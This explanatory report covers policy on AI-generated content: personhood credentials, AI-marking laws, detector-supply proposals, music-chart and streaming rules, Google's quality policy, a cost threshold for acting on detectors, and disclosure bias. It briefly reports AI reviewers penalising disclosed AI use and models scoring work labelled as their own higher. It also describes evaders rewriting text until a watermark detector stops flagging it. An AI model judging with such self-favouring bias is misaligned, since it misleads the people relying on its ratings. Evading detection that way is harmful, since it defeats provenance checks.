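### Verified accounts and proof of personhood

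A verified account links a record to someone whose identity the site has checked. A personhood credential is a more private alternative. An issuer checks once that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. The holder can then prove to a website that they are a real person without giving a name, and the system can limit each person to one account on that site.

Such limits make it harder to create many fake customers, much as purchase verification does, because each one would need a credential. But people could sell or lend their credentials, and an AI agent could act through its owner's account. The scheme would also exclude people who can't or won't pass the issuer's check.

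Neither system shows who wrote the text, since a verified person can paste an AI answer. A fingerprint or face scan at login wouldn't have stopped the ICML reviewers who broke the ban on AI, because they were present.

Recording the writing process, as Dycke and colleagues did, would provide stronger evidence. Outside such a study, though, a writer could type out a chatbot's answer from another device. Recording would also be far more intrusive than a login check, perhaps too intrusive for a product review.

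### Marking laws in December 2026

The EU, California and China all require some marking of AI content, but only the EU and China include text.

| Place | Marks required on | In force since |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Text, images, audio and video | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems |
| California | Images, audio and video from large providers | 2 August 2026 |
| China | Text, images, audio and video | 1 September 2025 |

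Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to ensure that AI output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply, so the requirement now applies to both new and older systems.

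The Act could permit weak marks, because it requires technical solutions to be effective, robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible". It also exempts tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input, so text that a person wrote and a model polished may lawfully carry no mark.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling of AI-generated content* (2026) describes a separate duty for publishers to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest. According to the think tank CEPA, the duty doesn't apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text or taken editorial control. A news site that edits its AI drafts can therefore publish them without a visible label.

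California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to embed origin information in AI-made images, video and audio and to offer detection tools, but CEPA notes that the act doesn't cover text. It takes effect on 2 August 2026, according to CREATe (2026), a research centre at the University of Glasgow.

China requires both visible and hidden labels. The hidden label is stored in a file's metadata, so it is lost when someone copies only the text. China also requires platforms to check uploaded files for these labels. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act places no such duty on search engines or review sites, so a provider can comply even if no ranking system reads its marks.

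### Should AI companies have to supply detectors?

Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem*, argue that records should be marked at their source. Under their proposal, a company would have to demonstrate a reliable detector for its system's output before releasing the system to the public. It would also have to make the detector publicly available, though it could keep the code secret. They say the idea influenced the AI Act.

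The case for this rule is that the company has information nobody else has. It holds the watermark key, and it could keep a private log of everything its models write, which a detector could search for matching text. The log could catch copied code that a watermark misses, but the company would have to store users' output, and short, common sentences would match by coincidence. *If reliable AI content detection tools become available, should we use them?*, a summary of the proposal, adds that only the company sees the prompts, so only the company could report how much of a text came from the user.

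Knott and colleagues also think that companies have their own reasons to build detectors, such as keeping their models' output out of future training data. But this gives a company no reason to share its detector. Google could use a private one to filter its training data, while a small review site would have no detector.

If the public can use a watermark detector, an evader can keep rewriting a text until the detector stops flagging it. OpenAI gives a different reason for restricting its text detector, the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Nemecek and colleagues mention designs that let anyone check a watermark without being able to forge it, but these don't stop an evader from using trial and error. They also suggest giving accredited organisations access to the detector's score, which could let search engines and review sites use it without making it public.

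The proposal is hardest to apply to open-weight models, because a company can't control how people run its model after they download it. The summary therefore recommends restricting the release of the most advanced models, in agreement with critics of open weights. Restrictions would also keep useful models from researchers and small companies, and they wouldn't affect the copies people already have.

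## Is it better to exclude, label or rank separately?

Labelling is usually the best default, because a wrong label does less harm than hiding or removing someone's work. Exclusion makes more sense where a ranking exists to honour human work, as official music charts partly do. In web search, there is more reason to rank a page by its quality than by its origin. Separate rankings are rare, and nobody seems to have measured their effects. But labels depend on people admitting that they used AI, and they have less reason to do so if they would lose listeners or a place at a conference.

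### Who wants what, and why

The recording industry argues for excluding some AI-made tracks from charts. IFPI (2026), which represents record companies worldwide, now admits a track made with AI to the charts it manages only if the track is "substantially human made", the AI service was lawful and authorised, and nobody appears to have manipulated the streams. Its chief executive, Victoria Oakley, said that charts celebrate human artistry as well as tracking sales.

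ARIA (2026), Australia's recording industry association, adopted similar rules in August and bars wholly AI-generated tracks from its charts. Its chief executive, Annabelle Herd, argued that rewarding unlicensed AI music in the charts would undercut the artists whose recordings were used to build the AI services. This argument doesn't justify barring tracks made with licensed services. Herd also called the charts a transparent measurement of the music Australia consumes. Protecting artists conflicts with measuring consumption when an AI track is popular, because a chart that omits the track doesn't fully reflect what people play.

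Streaming services exclude AI-generated music from recommendations instead. Deezer started in 2025, and Spotify followed in August 2026. According to Stereogum's *Spotify Announces Badge For "AI Personas," Will Exclude Their Music From Recommendations* (2026), Spotify labels the profiles of fully AI-generated artists and stops recommending their music. Spotify had excluded 50 million tracks by October, according to Houghton's *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (2026).

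A second group wants to label AI music and let listeners choose. In July 2026 eight music organisations proposed common labels for streaming services, saying that fans want to know whether and how artists used AI (IFPI, *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI*, 2026). IFPI supports both labels on streaming services and exclusion from charts. Deezer doesn't recommend AI tracks but still pays for their streams, because its chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, thinks they have value for users who choose them (Terroy, *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand*, 2026).

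Separate ranking has fewer supporters. HackerOne split its leaderboard, and in September 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a video feed with only AI-generated clips. PYMNTS's *Social Media Overhaul Platforms to Separate Human, AI Content* describes Vibes as part of Meta's plan to build generative tools into its apps, so protecting human creators was probably not the main aim. The separation is also incomplete, because users can share the clips in Meta's other apps. A second list can give AI-made records an audience without displacing human ones, but the operator has to assign every record to one list, even those of mixed authorship.

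### Google's rule on quality

Google takes the fourth position, that a page's origin should not decide its rank. As of late November 2026, Google's spam policy prohibits "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, "no matter how it's created". Its examples include using AI to generate pages that add no value for users and stitching together text from other websites. Google may rank offending sites lower or remove them from its results.

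An earlier version of Google's policy covered automatically generated content. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) explains that the new rule applies to content produced by automation, human effort or both. Google therefore doesn't have to determine who wrote a page before acting against it. Google also employs people to rate search results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Generative AI Mentions In Google's Search Quality Rater Guidelines* quotes their instructions, under which AI use alone doesn't determine a page's rating.

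In its guidance on AI content, Google requires sellers who use its Merchant Center to label AI-generated product titles and descriptions and supply them separately from other text. For ordinary web pages, it only suggests that publishers consider explaining how they made the content.

The main objection to judging quality is that it takes time. In Search Engine Land's *Google's shifting approach to AI content*, the search consultant Mark Williams-Cook described a website, built in a few hours, with 10,000 pages of video game questions and answers written by GPT-3. Google indexed most of the pages within three months and at the peak sent the site over 100 visitors a day. Traffic from Google fell by a quarter after about four months and stopped a month later, while Bing sent visitors throughout.

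This was one site, and the article dates from 2023, so it is weak evidence of how fast Google reacts now. Still, if a site takes hours to build and a search engine takes months to judge it, spam can be profitable even if the judgement is always right in the end. A detector could help Google choose which new sites to check first. An honest publisher flagged by mistake would then face an early quality check rather than a penalty.

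### How sure does an operator need to be?

An operator who does want to act on origin can make two mistakes. Let A be the cost of treating a human-made record as AI-made, B the cost of missing an AI-made record, and p the probability that the record is AI-made. Acting has an average cost of (1 − p) · A, and leaving the record alone has an average cost of p · B. Acting is cheaper when:

p > A / (A + B)

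If mistaking a human-generated record for an AI-generated one is as bad as missing an AI-generated one, the operator should act when the probability that a record is AI-generated is above 50%. If a false accusation is nine times worse than a miss, the threshold is 90%.

The next table applies the rule to three actions. The values are illustrative, and B is always 1. The last two columns show whether a single flag from the imaginary detector described earlier would justify each action. That detector catches 90% of AI records and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 1% of the collection is AI-made, a flagged record has a 48% chance of being AI-made. If 24% of the collection is AI-made, the chance is 97%.

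| Action | A | Threshold | Enough at 1% prevalence? | Enough at 24% prevalence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halve a page's weight in training | 1 | 50% | No, just short | Yes |
| Hide a song from recommendations | 20 | 95% | No | Yes |
| Remove an account | 1,000 | 99.9% | No | No |

If a developer gives a human-written page half as much weight in training, the page's author loses nothing and the developer loses very little. A musician whose song disappears from recommendations loses listeners and income. Someone who loses an account may lose years of work and an audience.

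At 24% prevalence, a detector with the same sensitivity would justify removing an account only if it wrongly flagged fewer than about one in 3,500 human records. ICML's hidden phrases easily met that standard.

The rule also explains much of the disagreement between Google and the music industry. An accurate and useful AI-written page does no harm in a search engine, so B is close to zero and the threshold is close to 100%. Google would have no reason to remove the page even if it were certain a model wrote it. Any AI-generated hit defeats the purpose of a chart meant to celebrate human musicians, so B is high and the threshold is lower.

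Operators may set the threshold too low because the musician bears most of A, while the platform bears much of B in complaints and lost trust. Appeals can reduce A. ARIA, for example, lets artists contest an exclusion and submit evidence that their recording is eligible. If an appeals process undid three-quarters of the harm from hiding a song, A would fall from 20 to 5 and the threshold from 95% to 83%. The appeal would have to be quick, since a song may have lost its chance of success by the time the operator restores it.

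### What labels do to judges

A label can change how people and models rate a record, even though labeling seems to do very little harm because the record keeps its place.

Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, tested this with 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, which requires authors to describe their AI use. They changed only that description and had six AI reviewers rate each version on a scale from 0 to 10. Five of the reviewers were Claude and Gemini models. The sixth, Jev, returns probabilities for each possible rating and writes no text. Across 23,652 reviews, these were the differences from a statement that the authors had used no AI:

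| What the statement disclosed | Change in average rating | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI helped with writing, code or research | −0.07 to +0.13 | For no reviewer |
| An AI agent planned and ran the experiments | −0.48 to +0.03 | For three of the six |
| AI did all the work | −4.12 to −0.22 | For all six |

Even a small penalty for disclosing AI use can get a paper rejected. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference in which one AI reviewer rated every paper and the best 27.4% were accepted. They then added a disclosure to one accepted paper at a time, stating that an agent had run the experiments. For the three reviewers with a significant penalty, the share of accepted papers that were now rejected was 8 to 18 percentage points higher than after a second review without the disclosure. Real conferences use several reviewers and an area chair, so the effect there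 is probably smaller.

Leysen and colleagues call the penalty a bias because the reviewers had the whole paper and marked it down without checking anything. That is partly fair, but a reviewer can't verify experiments from a PDF and may have a legitimate reason to trust them less if an agent ran them. The study also used only one wording for each level of AI use. The statement that AI did all the work was the only disclosure of AI use that didn't say the authors accepted responsibility, and that omission may explain some of its penalty.

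A false label can affect scores as much as a correct one, so mislabelling can also do harm. Chae and colleagues had ten models choose sets of 20 story ideas from a shared list and then score the sets. Nobody wrote any stories, so writing style couldn't influence the judges. The researchers labelled each set as the judge's own or as another language model's, and half of these labels were false. On a seven-point scale, sets with the "own" label scored 0.43 points higher on average, whoever had chosen them. In a second test, with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered scores for feasibility. Both labels referred to AI, so the study doesn't show how models react to a human label.

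Human readers don't always penalise AI text. Leysen and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Akpinar and colleagues, in which machine learning experts rated three versions of a paper's abstract, one written by people, one generated by a model and one edited by a model. Experts who knew which was which rated all three higher than experts who had to guess, and they chose the edited version most often. Perhaps the experts who had to guess were suspicious of every version.

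In other experiments that Leysen and colleagues cite, disclosing AI use counted against the text. When a news article carried a line disclosing help from AI tools, both human readers and two models rated it slightly lower (Cheong and colleagues, 2025). Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that the label "AI-generated" hurts headlines mainly because readers assume that no person was involved. A more precise label might therefore hurt less. Leysen and colleagues know of no experiment on whether a disclosure statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating of a paper.

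### When honesty costs something

If disclosing AI use lowers a record's score or hides the record from an audience, people have a reason not to disclose it. Leysen and colleagues expect authors to understate the AI's role for this reason. Many already disclose nothing. In a study of journals by He and Bu (2026), which Leysen and colleagues cite, papers with statistical signs of AI use outnumbered papers with a disclosure by roughly 40 to one.

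Missing labels are misleading when people conceal their use of AI. Suppose that 240 of 1,000 records are AI-made. If 90% of their makers disclose this, only 24 of the 784 unlabeled records are AI-made, or 3%. If one in 40 discloses, as in the journals, 234 of the 994 unlabeled records are AI-made, or 24%. That is about the same share as among all the records, so a reader learns almost nothing from a missing label. The penalty also puts makers who disclose at a disadvantage to those who don't.

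Punishing concealment can restore the incentive to disclose, but the penalty has to be severe if few people get caught. A musician who would lose 1,000 plays by disclosing AI use, and who has a one-in-six chance of being caught hiding it, gains by hiding it unless the penalty takes away more than 6,000 plays. One in six is roughly the share of rule-breakers that ICML caught with hidden phrases.

An operator can also make disclosure cheaper:

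- **Promise not to penalise it.** In Spotify's *Fighting Impersonation, Spam, and Deception*, published in September 2025, the company said that its AI credits were not about down-ranking tracks whose makers disclosed AI use. Its 2026 rule leaves human artists who use AI in recommendations, but gives the maker of a fully AI-generated artist a reason to invent a human one.
- **Collect the information without showing it to the judge.** Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences keep AI-use statements from their AI reviewers. The conference could still publish the statement with the accepted paper.
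- **Make disclosure a condition of entry.** IFPI's chart rules require that streaming services show listeners when a recording involved AI. A musician who used AI in a small role can disclose it and stay eligible, but risks exclusion by hiding it.

The last approach works only for permitted uses. Someone with a wholly AI-generated track would lose their chart place by admitting it, so IFPI still depends on detection for those tracks. ARIA has increased the penalty for getting caught, since it can remove a track retrospectively and ask for the return of a number-one award.

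A penalty would matter less if everyone disclosed. When a conference accepts a fixed share of papers, subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change which ones get in. But the AI reviewers marked some papers down more than others, so universal disclosure wouldn't completely remove the problem.

### Where mixed work belongs

People often agree on how a work was made but disagree about how to treat mixed authorship, so better detectors can't settle the question. Fortune (2026) describes a version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" that an Australian producer made with AI-generated vocals and drums. It reached number two on ARIA's chart of Australian singles in May 2026 and was still fourth in late August. The public already knew that a model had produced the vocals and drums, so a perfect detector would only confirm it.

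ARIA bars wholly AI-generated tracks but accepts those in which AI has a supporting role. A track with an AI lead singer and human songwriters and a human producer fits neither description. ARIA decides such cases using the industry's new label definitions. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the "AI-generated" label includes tracks with AI-generated lead vocals, so this track would probably count as AI-generated even though people wrote and produced it.

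Songwriting is harder still. In January, IFPI's Swedish branch barred a song by the AI artist Jacub from the national chart because it judged the song to be mainly AI-generated. The people behind the song replied that human songwriters and producers had directed the work. Steve Canfield argues in Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) that chart compilers have no agreed definition of "substantially human made" and no test for who wrote a verse or a chord progression. Even with such a test, they would have to decide how many AI-written lines a song may contain.

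Spotify avoids part of the problem by classifying artists rather than songs. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the company said that artists use AI in many different ways, but that Spotify can help determine whether a profile represents an actual human. This boundary is clearer, but a real person could still release entirely AI-generated music.

Labels can also describe degrees or kinds of AI use. The industry's standard has two labels. "AI-generated" means that AI made all or the primary portion of a recording's creative elements, and "AI-assisted" means that people performed the lead vocal and main instruments but used AI for some expressive elements. MusicRadar describes Apple Music's tags, which record separately whether AI contributed to the artwork, recording, composition or video. The three systems treat the same songs differently:

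| System | AI vocals on a song that people wrote | AI lyrics that a person sings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deezer's single label for fully AI tracks | No label | No label |
| The industry's two labels | "AI-generated" | No label |
| Apple Music's tags | Tag for the recording | Tag for the composition |

A yes-or-no label for AI use can become useless. Leysen and colleagues read the AI-use statements of 160 papers, and none reported using no AI. In 61, AI had helped at most with tasks such as wording, translation or finding literature, while in 24 it had done some of the research largely on its own. An "AI used" label would have treated all of these papers alike. The AI reviewers did distinguish between such levels, penalising agents but not assistance.

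With grades, people who would once have hidden their AI use can instead claim a lower grade of AI use, which is harder to disprove. Lanternier said that AI-assisted tracks remain harder to detect than fully AI-generated ones. Some statements in the ICLR papers were also too vague to grade. For example, using AI to "assist with writing this paper" could mean polishing sentences or doing some of the research.

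Apple's approach seems the most useful for mixed authorship because it tags each element separately, so no one has to decide whether the whole work is human. A chart could then exclude songs with AI vocals, a songwriting prize could exclude songs with AI lyrics, and a listener could ignore both tags. But the approach relies on record labels and distributors to report AI use honestly, and Apple's threshold for the recording tag, "a material portion" of the recording, needs a definition.

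### What listeners say they want

The largest recent survey comes from Deezer, which commissioned the polling company Ipsos to question 9,000 people in eight countries. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports these results:

| Opinion | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Services should clearly label both AI-generated and AI-assisted music | 80% |
| Streaming users who want to know when a service recommends fully AI-generated music | 72% |
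| Major charts shouldn't include fully AI-generated tracks alongside human-made ones | 60% |
| Streaming users who would like to filter out fully AI-generated music | 41% |

Deezer sells an AI-music detector, so it benefits from results that show demand for labels and filters. Respondents also give up nothing by agreeing that services should label music. The survey doesn't measure how many people would change what they play after seeing a label, and Lanternier said that listeners replay AI songs they like as they would any other.

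Deezer also emphasises that 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while 57% of its new subscribers from other services had at least one such track in their libraries. The comparison suggests that many listeners don't notice AI music, but it can't show how many are mistaken, because the figures cover different groups and the second relies on Deezer's own detector.

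In the first and last rows of the table, twice as many people want labels as want a filter, although the two questions went to slightly different groups. Many listeners apparently want to know which music is AI-generated but don't want to avoid it, and 61% of streaming users would try a fully AI-generated track out of curiosity. This supports labeling AI tracks in recommendations and letting listeners filter them out, rather than excluding them for everyone as Deezer does. The majority supports excluding AI tracks from charts, where exclusion is easier to justify because one list has to serve every listener.
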